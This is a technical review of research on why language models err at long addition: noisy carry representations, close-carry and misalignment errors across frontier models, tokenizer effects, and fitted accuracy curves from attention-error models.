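GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with imprecise reading. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, usually too low. Answers that were 10 too low were no more likely than other errors to come from sums whose units produce a carry, which is evidence against missed carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suspect that the errors arise in the step that converts the helix into an answer.

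### A carry of 1.02

The 1.02 turns in 47 + 55 are one full turn and a little more, and the full turn is the carry. Wen and colleagues define the same quantity for longer numbers and call it the carry potential. If r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on, the carry potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9 and the units digits to 12, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and the carry is 1. In 147 + 252, Φ is 0.99, so the carry is 0.

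Their main experiment used Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. They repeated parts of it with Gemma-3-4B on numbers of the same length and with Qwen3-8B on sums of three 12-digit numbers. All three models write one digit per token. The researchers stopped each answer at its first mistake, so that earlier errors could not cause the ones they studied.

They mostly examined the last layer as the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer. Its activity formed ten clusters, one for each digit written, and each cluster split into three groups according to the incoming carry (0, 1 or 2). Additions with the same column sum formed a path from one cluster to the next. For instance, a column that sums to 1 gives a 1, 2 or 3 depending on the carry. Positions along a path followed Φ quite smoothly, and wrong answers tended to lie in the gaps between clusters.

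Wen and colleagues then trained simple probes on this activity:

| What the probe read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model wrote | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| Incoming carry | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model was right | 82.4% |

Random guessing would get the last of these right half the time. The activity therefore separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with no sharp dividing line. The probes could also recover the correct digit in many cases where the model wrote a wrong one.

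To test causation, the researchers pushed the activity along one of the paths. In a sum with Φ = 1.96, where the model had wrongly written 5, a push of about 0.1 changed the answer to 4. In a sum with Φ = 2.36, where 5 was correct, it took a push of about 0.5 to change the answer. They show only four sums, but the pushes needed are in the order that a continuous carry would give.

Most of this evidence comes from the last layer, where the activity directly sets the probability of each digit. If a model gives similar probabilities to 4 and 5, its activity there will lie between those two clusters, whatever the reason. So the paths are also compatible with a yes-or-no carry that the model represents with varying confidence. The probe for the plain carry did better than the one for Φ, which doesn't support the continuous account, although the two probes were trained differently.

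Networks can learn a discrete carry. The accurate small networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* did, and *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit incoming carry in a small multiplication network. Wen and colleagues also examined two small addition networks. The partly trained one had continuous paths like Qwen's, while the fully trained one had more isolated clusters. A continuous carry may therefore be typical of models that have only partly learned to add.

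### From reading noise to an accuracy curve

Wen and colleagues assume that the model reads Φ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s and rounds the result down. An error is likely when Φ is close to a whole number and very unlikely when it is near 0.5 or 1.5. If d is the distance from Φ down to the nearest whole number, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(d/s) + Q((1 − d)/s),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Plotted against Φ, the errors should form a row of bathtubs with peaks at the whole numbers. Qwen3-4B's errors do look like this, and the best-fitting curve has s ≈ 0.05 and R² = 0.80.

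In one of the paper's examples, 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, the model wrote 9 instead of 8 as the seventh digit. Φ was 0.899, so the correct carry was 0. To cause this error, the noise had to raise the reading by 0.101, to 1. That is about two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time.

The accuracy curve requires the average chance of an error over all sums. With random digits, the fractional part of Φ is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is

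2s/√(2π) ≈ 0.8s.

This holds for any number of operands. It agrees with the paper's definitions as long as s is measured in units of one carry and is the same in every column. If the errors in different columns are also independent, a sum of two L-digit numbers has an exact-match accuracy of about

A(L) = (1 − 0.8s)^(L−1).

(The carry out of the leading column gives one more chance of an error, which this formula leaves out.)

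With s = 0.05, each carry goes wrong 4% of the time. Accuracy would be 69% at 10 digits, 46% at 20 and 14% at 50. It would reach 50% at about 18 digits, or at about 174 digits with a tenth of the noise. Accuracy decays exponentially only if s stays constant, and it would fall faster if the noise grew with the amount of text.

In this formula, adding operands raises the error rate only if it also raises s. In the fits, s rises from 0.05 for three operands to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five, which implies error rates of about 4%, 10% and 20% per carry.

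### Why noise looks like a short lookahead

Each column counts for a tenth as much as the one to its left. In a sum of two numbers, the first column to the right contributes at most 1.8 to Φ, the second at most 0.18 and the third at most 0.018. With s = 0.05, the noise almost completely masks the third column's contribution and partly masks the second's. The model would therefore appear to use the first column and occasionally the second, even though its lookahead has no fixed limit.

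The two accounts can give the same curve. A one-column lookahead with a coin flip gets 5% of carries wrong, and so does noise with s ≈ 0.063. Matching a two-column lookahead would require s ≈ 0.006.

They differ on sums whose next column is 9. The table gives the share of correct first digits for the five carry patterns that Baeumel and colleagues tested, calculated with the value fitted to Qwen3-4B, s = 0.05, and assuming random digits within each pattern.

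| Carry pattern | Noise, s = 0.05 | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't sum to 9 | almost 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 68% | 68% | 77% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 76% | 75% | 71% |

The agreement with Gemma-2-2B is very close, but some of it must be luck, because the noise value comes from a different model adding three much longer numbers. Still, any small amount of noise would put both of the last two rows above 50%, and a coin flip could not. Gemma-2-9B scored 94% and 80% on those rows, so matching its scores would take less noise and a slight tendency to carry.

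A sharper test would keep the sum of the tens digits at 9 and vary the units. In 145 + 255, Φ is 1.00, and noise of 0.05 should make the model miss the carry half the time. In 149 + 259, Φ is 1.08, and the model should miss the carry only about 5% of the time. A model using a strict one-column lookahead would miss the carry equally often in both sums.

### Has anyone predicted accuracy from the noise?

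The published values of s were fitted to the errors in the models' answers, but they don't reproduce the models' exact-match accuracy very well. The predictions below assume one carry for every answer digit except the units.

| Model | Operand length (three numbers) | Fitted s | Accuracy implied by s | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.05 | 67% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 0.07 | 56% | 32% |
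| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 0.05 | 61% | 56% |

Only Qwen3-8B's score comes close to what the fit implies. Qwen3-4B's score would require an error rate of about 12% per carry, three times what the fit implies. Other kinds of mistake are unlikely to explain the difference, since 93% of the errors counted at the fifth digit were off by one. The first and last digits follow different error patterns, which may explain some of the difference. So the bathtub may describe where errors occur better than how many there are.

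The same idea worked less well for multiplication. *Close enough?* fitted the noise curve to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers and got s = 0.13 with an R² of −1.74, a worse fit than a flat line. Φ can reach 17 in such products, and the model has to form the partial products before it can add them, so we can infer little about addition from this failure.

The probe for Φ gives a rough estimate of s from the activations instead. It put 7.9% of readings on the wrong side of a whole number. If Gaussian noise caused those mistakes, s would be between about 0.08 and 0.1, depending on how the test data were balanced. That would imply an accuracy of 44–52% for Qwen3-4B, which is closer to the measured 28% than the accuracy predicted from the fitted s. But the probe makes mistakes of its own, and this estimate can't separate them from the model's noise.

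*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) measured how well activations preserve long numbers. At the last token of a number in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe read the preceding three-digit token with 99% accuracy. Its accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. In a larger Llama model, probes found the right result of a calculation more often when the model answered correctly. Neither measurement gives an error rate for longer sums, and attention can still retrieve digits that the last token doesn't hold.

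None of these studies measures s inside a model and uses it to predict that model's accuracy at an untested length or a larger model's accuracy. Such a prediction would also need a rule for how s changes with number length and model size, which Wen and colleagues leave to future work. They expect longer numbers to add noise, yet their fits give the same s for Qwen3-8B at 12 digits as for Qwen3-4B at 10. Because size and length changed together, the benefit of a larger model could have offset the effect of longer numbers.

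## Close carries and misaligned numbers in frontier models

Wen and colleagues could look for noise inside Qwen and Gemma because anyone can download those models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't offer Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 for download, so outside researchers see only the answers. They can still learn a good deal from a wrong answer about how the sum went wrong. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues sorted thousands of such mistakes into types and built a simple model of one type.

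### Ten thousand sums per model

Bie and colleagues at Google tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and four Google systems: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code, and the open model Gemma 3 27B. They gave each model 10,000 sums, and in each sum the two numbers had the same number of digits. They tried other prompts, but none gave significantly better accuracy.

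The lenient grading accepted any reply that contained the right sum, but a sum written with a space, such as "1 234" for 1234, counted as wrong.

Gemini with code, the one system that stayed accurate on long numbers, still made mistakes when it didn't run a script or when it miscopied the result. The other six curves fall unevenly, but much of the unevenness is due to chance. With 100 sums per length, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the accuracies at two neighbouring lengths can easily differ by 7 points. The researchers therefore also plotted an average over ten lengths. But part of the unevenness in GPT-5's curve follows a regular pattern that chance doesn't explain.

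### Two kinds of mistake

The first kind is the close-carry error. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens total 10, including the carry from the units, so a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 3. In 147 + 252 = 399, the tens total 9, and a model that carries wrongly starts with 4. To find such errors, Bie and colleagues located the first wrong digit from the left in each answer. They counted a close-carry error if that digit was one too small and the column to its right totalled 10, or one too large and that column totalled 9.

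These are exactly the columns where the carry potential is within 0.1 of 1. Wen and colleagues found that carry errors inside their models were concentrated near such boundaries, while other errors were more scattered.

If a model wrote digits that were one too high or too low at random places, about 10% of those errors would fall into this class by accident, because about 10% of columns total 9 and another 10% total 10. The actual errors were much more concentrated. When the researchers plotted the size of the first wrong digit's error against the next column's total, the two close-carry combinations were far more common than any other.

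The second kind is misalignment. The right answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. A model that moves the first number one place to the left adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 instead, which gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues looked for shifts of up to ten places in either direction and required at least the first six digits of the answer to match the shifted sum. They didn't require a longer match because models tend to make further mistakes later in the answer. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 times. They excluded answers that repeated one of the two numbers.

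The table gives the share of each model's mistakes that belong to one of the two kinds.

| Model | Mistakes explained | Digits per token | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | no fixed direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
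| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude's mistakes were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. Across all the models, 9,347 wrong answers were consistent with only a close-carry error, 8,081 with only a misalignment, and 543 with both. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, close-carry errors usually made only a few digits of the answer wrong, while misalignments made many wrong.

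Some models also gave answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, sometimes thousands of digits long. Many other mistakes remain unexplained, especially for Gemma and GPT-5.

### What an answer can show about its cause

Both kinds of error are identified from the answer alone, and different calculations can lead to the same answer. Take 142 + 263 = 405, where the tens total 10. A model that misses the carry may write 395, since the models that Baeumel and colleagues tested tended to give wrong answers close to the right one. But a model that misreads the 4 in 142 as a 3 and then adds correctly also gets 395. The test counts both as close carries, even though the second is a reading error.

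Two of the earlier accounts lead to different predictions for the same sum, 142 + 263. Its tens digits, 4 and 6, sum to 10, so a model that looks ahead one column should have no trouble with the carry. Such a model has to guess only when the tens digits sum to 9, which happens in 10 of every 19 close carries. If the carry is a noisy quantity, the model should have trouble with 142 + 263 too. Bie and colleagues put tens digits that sum to 9 and to 10 in one class. Scoring them separately would test the lookahead rule on frontier models without access to their internals.

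It's also unclear how many of these answers came from a single pass through the network, since a model like GPT-5 can reason before it replies. If it did, a misaligned answer could come from columns that don't line up in its hidden reasoning, and studies of one-pass circuits wouldn't explain that error.

Gemma 3 27B is the only model in the table whose internals researchers can inspect, so they could check whether an internal carry signal is wrong when the answer contains a close-carry error. Wen and colleagues have some evidence of this kind from Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model in the same family.

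### One error rate for all close carries

Bie and colleagues suggest that close-carry errors are independent accidents. In their model, the network writes the answer from left to right and gets every digit right until it reaches a close carry. There it fails with probability p. If it succeeds, it continues to the next close carry, where it again fails with probability p. With n close carries in the problem, the chance of a right answer is

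(1 − p)ⁿ.

They note that this is the formula behind a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun about models that write one token at a time. But here the exponent counts only the risky columns.

To test the formula, they selected problems with exactly 15 close carries (typically about 75 digits long) and left out those on which a language model made another kind of mistake. For each language model, they then chose the value of p that made the formula match the observed share of wrong answers. This step can't fail, because some value of p will always match a single measured share.

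The main test was where the first error occurred. If each close carry fails independently with probability p, the chance of getting exactly i right before the first failure is p(1 − p)^i. First errors should therefore be most common at the first close carry and become gradually rarer towards the right. The measured positions were often close to this curve, particularly for Gemma 3 27B.

The test is harder to pass for a weak model than for a strong one. With p = 5%, the share of problems whose first error comes at a given close carry falls from 5% at the first carry to 2.4% at the fifteenth. With p = 1%, it falls only from 1% to 0.87%, and it would take a very large sample to distinguish that from a flat line. Only about 440 of the 10,000 sums should have exactly 15 close carries.

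Several models also made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry. Bie and colleagues connect this with a general rise in accuracy on the lowest digits. A short lookahead could also contribute, because about one in five of the last close carries in these problems is in the units column. No carry can enter that column, so a model that looks one column ahead never has to guess there.

Evidence from another model suggests that some close carries are harder than others. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compared problems with different carry patterns at three stages of a model's training. The model got 96.8–100% of answers right on the easiest pattern, where a carry ran across every digit, but only 65.6–73.8% on the hardest, where the digits suggest a carry but don't form a long chain.

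This is hard to reconcile with the independent model. If the long carries pass through columns that sum to 9, each of those columns totals 10 with the incoming carry and is a close carry, so these problems should be the hardest. They may be easy because problems constructed this way look alike. The paper does find some of them easier than more varied problems with shorter chains. Random sums contain few long chains, so the independent model could still describe them fairly well. Its fit is disputed even there, because other work finds that independent errors match measured accuracy poorly.

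### From close carries to operand length

Bie and colleagues state their formula in terms of close carries, not digits. Their paper doesn't include the curve for operand length, but deriving it from the formula requires only the digit statistics.

If no carry comes in, a column totals 9 or 10 when its digits sum to 9 or 10, which 10 + 9 = 19 of the 100 possible pairs do. If a carry comes in, the digits have to sum to 8 or 9, and again 9 + 10 = 19 pairs do. The chance of a close carry is therefore 19% in both cases, whatever happened in the columns to the right. (The leading column differs slightly because its digits can't be 0.) Each column then causes an error with probability 0.19p, so accuracy on L-digit numbers is

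A(L) = (1 − 0.19p)^L

if close carries are the only source of error.

| Error rate per close carry (p) | 20 digits | 50 digits | 100 digits | Half-accuracy length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 91% | 83% | 364 |
| 5% | 83% | 62% | 38% | 73 |
| 10% | 68% | 38% | 15% | 36 |
| 26% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |

The last row corresponds to a strict one-column lookahead with coin flips, which fails in 5% of columns, or 26% of close carries on average.

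This is the same product curve, now with a reason for the error on each digit but still no value for the error rate. Estimating p from mistakes on 75-digit sums calibrates the curve to observed errors, so it is no longer a forecast. The curve also assumes that p is the same at all lengths, which the test with 15 close carries can't establish. That test compares positions within problems of similar length, so the first errors would appear in the same positions even if p were much lower at 20 digits than at 75.

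The curve suits Claude Opus 4.1 best, because most of its mistakes involve close carries. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, it leaves out the main cause of error, which is misalignment. If a model misaligns the numbers in a fraction m of sums of a given length, independently of its carrying, accuracy becomes (1 − m)(1 − 0.19p)^L. Nobody has derived m from anything known about these models, and it doesn't have to change smoothly with length.

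### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5 is more accurate when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three, most clearly for long numbers. The difference isn't reliable at any single length, but the test includes 33 lengths that are multiples of three and 67 that are not. Bie and colleagues drew a separate curve for each remainder after dividing the length by three, and the curve for remainder 0 was higher by more than chance would explain.

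The tokenizer's grouping of digits in threes may explain this. A 75-digit number fills 25 tokens exactly, while a 76-digit number has one digit left over for a final token and a 77-digit number has two. GPT-5 makes more mistakes when a number ends in a short token.

To see whether this holds more widely, the researchers measured how strongly each model's misalignment rate repeats at different intervals of length. The rate clearly repeated every three digits in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the Gemini and Gemma models, which tokenize each digit separately. This is good evidence for the tokenizer's role, because the explanation could have failed on any of the other five models.

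The size of the shifts supports the same conclusion. For every model except GPT-5, the usual shift is one token long, which is three digits for Claude and GPT-4o and one digit for the Google models. It's as if the model had paired each token of one number with the token next to its correct match in the other. The models other than GPT-5 nearly always shifted the first number left relative to the second, possibly because people usually write the longer number first.

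It's less clear why a short last token should cause a shift. Singh and Strouse attributed many of GPT-3.5's failures to mismatched chunks, but these can't produce the three-digit pattern by themselves, because an extra digit in the answer moves its chunks by one place whether or not the length is a multiple of three.

Short tokens don't fully explain misalignment either. The models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens might help by leaving fewer pieces to line up, 25 instead of 75 for a 75-digit number. A short piece at the end might undo part of that benefit.

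Tokens may also affect carries. Apart from the failures on longer answers, Singh and Strouse found 81 wrong answers from GPT-3.5, and 77 of them had a digit that was off by one. Nearly all of those digits were the last in their token, where the right digit depends on a carry from a token that the model hasn't written yet. If Claude made its close-carry errors in the same places, only a third of its close carries would be at risk, and their error rate would be three times the average. The accuracy curve, averaged over lengths, would hardly change, and neither would the position test, because close carries fall at random places within tokens.

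More recent Claude models seem to split numbers in the same way. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports counts from Anthropic's token counter, collected in September 2026, for numbers of 1 to 40 digits. For both Claude models in the study, the count rose at the 1st, 4th, 7th digit and so on, which fits grouping in threes from the left. Anthropic describes these counts as estimates. We can therefore predict a three-digit pattern in these models' accuracy before testing them, at least when they answer without working. A model that writes out its working could first rewrite the numbers with the digits grouped from the right. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 regained most of its lost accuracy when it repeated the problem this way.

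### Longer sums for newer models

Mohsenvand's comparison of newer models, which could reason at length, also included 300-digit sums. The table shows how many of the 20 sums at each length the models got right. The number in brackets is how many replies ran out of tokens.

| Model | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
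| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 (1) | 9 (8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 (17) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 17 | 6 (2) | 0 (15) |

The steepest drops in accuracy come mainly from token limits rather than errors in addition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only three of its 1,000-digit answers and got two of them right. Accuracy falls sharply at the length where the working no longer fits within the limit, and that length can't be predicted from how a model carries.

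GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed well within the limit, so it did not cause their mistakes. The 40 longest sums contain about 4,900 close carries. Even if all three of GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes were missed close carries, p would be only about 0.06%, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it would be about 0.08%. But the mistakes probably weren't all missed carries, because the two models' wrong answers differed from the right ones in anywhere from 1 to 637 digits. One wrong digit could be a missed carry, but hundreds look more like a shift or a lost digit. Mohsenvand did not sort the mistakes by type, and there were too few to show a pattern repeating every three digits.

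Working through a sum in writing doesn't guarantee this accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* gave Qwen3-32B 100 random sums at each length from 5 to 35 digits. At 35 digits, the model got 26% right when asked for just the sum and 14% when asked to plan and calculate step by step. With a prompt that prescribed an exact procedure for one column at a time, it got 39% right. If close carries caused all the errors in the direct answers, p would be about 20%, more than 200 times as high as for the two best models in the table.

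Most of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers were complete, so its scores allow a rough check of whether the error rate per column stays constant. It got 85% of 100-digit sums right. At the same error rate per column, it should get 0.85³ = 61% of 300-digit sums right, but it got 30%, or 33% of those it completed. With 20 sums per length, the gap could be chance, although the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4o also fell faster than a constant error rate would predict.

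## Attention errors that grow with length

GPT-3 and GPT-4o lost accuracy on longer sums faster than a constant error rate per digit would predict, and missed carries don't explain why. In *A model of errors in transformers* (ICML 2026), Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli propose that models give a little attention to digits they should ignore, and that longer problems contain more of these digits.

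### From stray attention to a wrong digit

Someone adding two 50-digit numbers on paper needs only two digits and a carry at each step, and the other 98 digits are irrelevant. An attention head finds the digits it needs by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. Better matches get larger weights, and the head returns a weighted average. If the parameters that produce the queries and keys are slightly off, irrelevant digits get some weight and distort the average.

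Raju and Netrapalli compare two imaginary transformers. The idealized model adds perfectly at every length. The effective model has the same architecture but slightly wrong parameters, and it gives the same answers as the real language model, mistakes included. The derivation has four steps:

1. Just before choosing each digit, the two models hold slightly different vectors (lists of numbers). The difference is the error vector.
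2. The output layer picks the digit whose own vector is closest. The digit is therefore wrong only if the error vector is longer than some threshold τ.
3. The whole answer is right if even the longest error vector in it stays below τ.
4. That longest vector has components in q directions. Each component follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²L^(2α), where σ and α do not depend on length.

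Accuracy can stay near 100% on short sums because of the second step. Each digit the model writes is exact, so a small error disappears before the next step.

The third step does not assume that errors at different digits are independent. Raju and Netrapalli report that the product curve, which does assume this, fits their data poorly. They also suggest why errors might be linked: the attention parameters stay fixed while the model writes its answer, so a wrong key computed for an early digit can cause errors at every later step.

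The value of α depends on how the small errors combine. Suppose 100 irrelevant digits each contribute an error of the same size. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total is about 10 times as large as a single error. The variance then grows in proportion to L, so α = 1/2. If they all point the same way, the total is 100 times as large, the variance grows as L², and α = 1. Raju and Netrapalli think the errors can line up because there are only ten digits. If a head makes poor use of position, it processes every 7 in the problem the same way, so each 7 pushes the average in the same direction.

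Some of this is quite speculative. Raju and Netrapalli chose the normal distribution mainly because it is simple, and the growth rate of the variance comes from a worst-case argument. The variance also can't keep growing forever, because an attention head returns an average of the vectors it reads, so its error can't be larger than the differences between those vectors. The variance can grow as L² only while the irrelevant digits together receive a small share of the attention.

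### Accuracy as a chi-squared probability

A chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables. With α = 1, the squared length of the longest error vector is σ²L² times such a variable. Raju and Netrapalli define r = qσ²/τ², so the accuracy on L-digit numbers is

A(L) = P(χ²_q < q/(rL²)).

They write the same probability with an incomplete gamma function, which also allows q to be a fraction.

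The parameter r is a noise rate. The average squared error is rL² times the squared threshold, so it equals the squared threshold when L = 1/√r. Accuracy at that length is 68% if q is 1, 63% if q is 2, and close to 50% if q is large. A model therefore starts to fail at a length of roughly 1/√r, unless q is well below 1.

Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as the number of plausible wrong directions, or roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. In the formula, q controls how abruptly accuracy falls. The table uses r = 0.0025, which puts 1/√r at 20 digits. The last column shows a product curve that reaches 50% at the same length.

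| Operand length | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 4 | q = 10 | Product curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 98% | 99.7% | almost 100% | 71% |
| 20 | 68% | 63% | 59% | 56% | 50% |
| 40 | 38% | 22% | 9% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 80 | 20% | 6% | 0.7% | almost 0% | 6% |

The clearest difference from the product curve is at 10 digits, where the threshold formula gives at least 95% in every column.

For long sums with α = 1, accuracy falls as L^(−2q) according to the paper's main text, but as L^(−q) according to the equation in its appendix. The appendix is right. When q is 1, accuracy should halve each time the length doubles, and in the table it falls from 38% at 40 digits to 20% at 80. The main text's exponent would have cut it to about a quarter. With either exponent, accuracy declines more slowly than an exponential in the long run, so any product curve eventually drops below it.

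### Eight tasks and 200,000 prompts

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Four of the eight tasks were plain addition, addition by a prescribed procedure, addition of binary numbers, and multiplication of 7869 by numbers of varying length. The other four were reversing a list, applying a chain of small multiplications and additions, finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list, and listing the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

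They usually gave each model 200 problems at each length, about 200,000 in total, and fitted r and q separately for every model and task. They report that the curves fit well in almost every case. The curves failed completely only on plain addition, though there were some smaller deviations, such as Flash doing worse than its curve on short lists.

The prompt for the Tower of Hanoi stated a simple rule that gives every move, but accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. Since the models didn't have to work out a method, Raju and Netrapalli conclude that small errors had accumulated. They offer the same explanation for errors in multiplication, which *Faith and Fate* (2023) had attributed to limits in how transformers combine steps.

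The next table gives the fitted values for the four tasks closest to this report's subject. The half-accuracy lengths follow from the formula. For multiplication, L is the number of digits in the factor that varies.

| Task | Model | r | q | Half-accuracy length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0041 | 1.5 | 20 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 0.0039 | 2.3 | 19 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0011 | 0.24 | formula fails |
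| Addition by a prescribed procedure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0017 | 3.5 | 27 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 0.0010 | 3.1 | 36 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0022 | 0.56 | 46 |
| Binary addition | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0078 | 9.5 | 12 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 0.0045 | 5.2 | 16 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0052 | 8.1 | 15 |
| Multiplication by 7869 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | 2.5 | 8 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 0.017 | 5.5 | 8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0079 | 4.8 | 12 |

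All three models did worse on binary addition than on ordinary decimal addition. Attention errors could explain this, because a string of zeros and ones gives a head even less to distinguish one digit from another. Carries could also explain it. A binary column passes on an incoming carry when its digits sum to 1, which happens in half of all columns, compared with a tenth in decimal addition, so long cascades of carries are much more common.

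The binary results are hard to reconcile with interpreting q as the number of plausible wrong digits. A binary digit has only one wrong alternative, while a decimal digit has nine, so q should be lower for binary addition. It is actually between 5 and 10, compared with 1.5 for Flash and 2.3 for DeepSeek on plain decimal addition. Grouping several binary digits into one token would create more alternatives, but Gemini 2.5 appears to tokenize digits individually. In a seminar abstract, Raju (2026) describes q as the mean number of wrong alternatives, which would explain why it can be fractional but not why it is higher for binary addition. It seems safer to treat q as a measure of how steep the curve is.

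### Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where errors varied erratically as the numbers got longer. The best-fitting value of q was 0.24, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions. With q that low, doubling the length of an already long sum would reduce accuracy by only about 15% of its value.

Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different algorithms for sums of different lengths. Their derivation requires a single effective model whose parameters don't change with length. If Pro switches between algorithms, no such model exists, and Pro's accuracy needn't follow one smooth curve.

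To test this, they repeated the task with a prompt that prescribes the procedure. For 123 and 4567, the prompt's own example, the model has to:

1. split both numbers into digits and reverse the two lists;
2. pair the digits by column, giving (3,7), (2,6), (1,5) and (0,4);
3. add each pair, giving 10, 8, 6 and 4;
4. work through the carries, giving 0, 9, 6 and 4;
5. reverse the result and join the digits into 4690.

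The prompt leaves out the word "addition" to avoid triggering methods the model has already learned. Raju and Netrapalli found that with this prompt all three models, including Pro, now followed the formula. Flash's half-accuracy length rose from 20 to 27 digits, and DeepSeek's rose from 19 to 36.

This is some evidence for their explanation, but the new prompt changed more than the consistency of the method. It also had Pro write out the digits in pairs, which should prevent many misalignments, and most of Pro's mistakes in the tests by Bie and colleagues were misalignments. So the repeat could have worked even if Pro had always used the same method and just lined up the numbers badly.

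The fit to Pro's new results is also less impressive than it sounds. With q = 0.56, the formula predicts 95% accuracy at 10 digits, 75% at 20 and still 37% at 80. That is a slow decline, whereas the threshold was supposed to explain a long plateau followed by a quick drop.

Raju and Netrapalli have published their data, so someone could sort Pro's wrong answers to see whether the types of mistake change with length, and perhaps which errors come from attention. Their slides for *A model of errors in transformers* include the sum 9627541239 + 2928938366 = 12556479605, which a model answered with 12556479065, swapping the 6 and the 0 near the end. The first wrong digit is 6 too small, so this isn't a close-carry error, and the earlier digits are all correct, so the numbers weren't misaligned from the start. An attention head that reads the right digits in the wrong order could produce such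 an answer, but one example isn't enough to tell how common this is.

### Accuracy that falls faster than an exponential

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the error rate rises with length. The study tested five models without tools, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and both versions of Gemini 2.5. The three tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding two numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Each prompt contained ten problems, and there were usually 100 problems at each length.

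That gave 19 accuracy curves, four of them for addition. For all 19, Hou and colleagues could reject the exponential decline that a constant error rate would produce. In every case, accuracy held up better than that at first and then fell faster. The letter task is the most informative because it has no carries. Each output letter depends on only one input letter, yet the error rate still rose with length, so missed carries can't be the only reason for such a rise.

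In another experiment, the symbol strings were split into pieces, the model multiplied each piece separately, and the results were then joined. Gemini 2.5 Pro's half-accuracy length rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If each step had a fixed error rate, splitting the task shouldn't have helped.

Hou and colleagues also conclude that errors at different steps are not independent, but the shape of the curve doesn't show this. Accuracy would also fall faster than exponentially if each digit failed independently, at a rate that was higher in longer problems. The evidence from Bie and colleagues for independent close-carry errors doesn't rule out this explanation. Testing whether errors cluster requires counting the wrong digits in each answer, but Hou and colleagues score only whole answers, as do Raju and Netrapalli.

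A good fit is also weak evidence about the mechanism. Hou and colleagues compared four two-parameter curves, and all fit the data about equally well. The curves' estimates of the half-accuracy length usually agreed to within 6%, but the data could not determine the curve's exact shape. The researchers describe their own model of interacting errors as phenomenological and leave the mechanism open. The 19 curves include addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on average the points lie about as close to the fitted curves as expected from chance variation. Pro's erratic results may therefore depend partly on the prompt.

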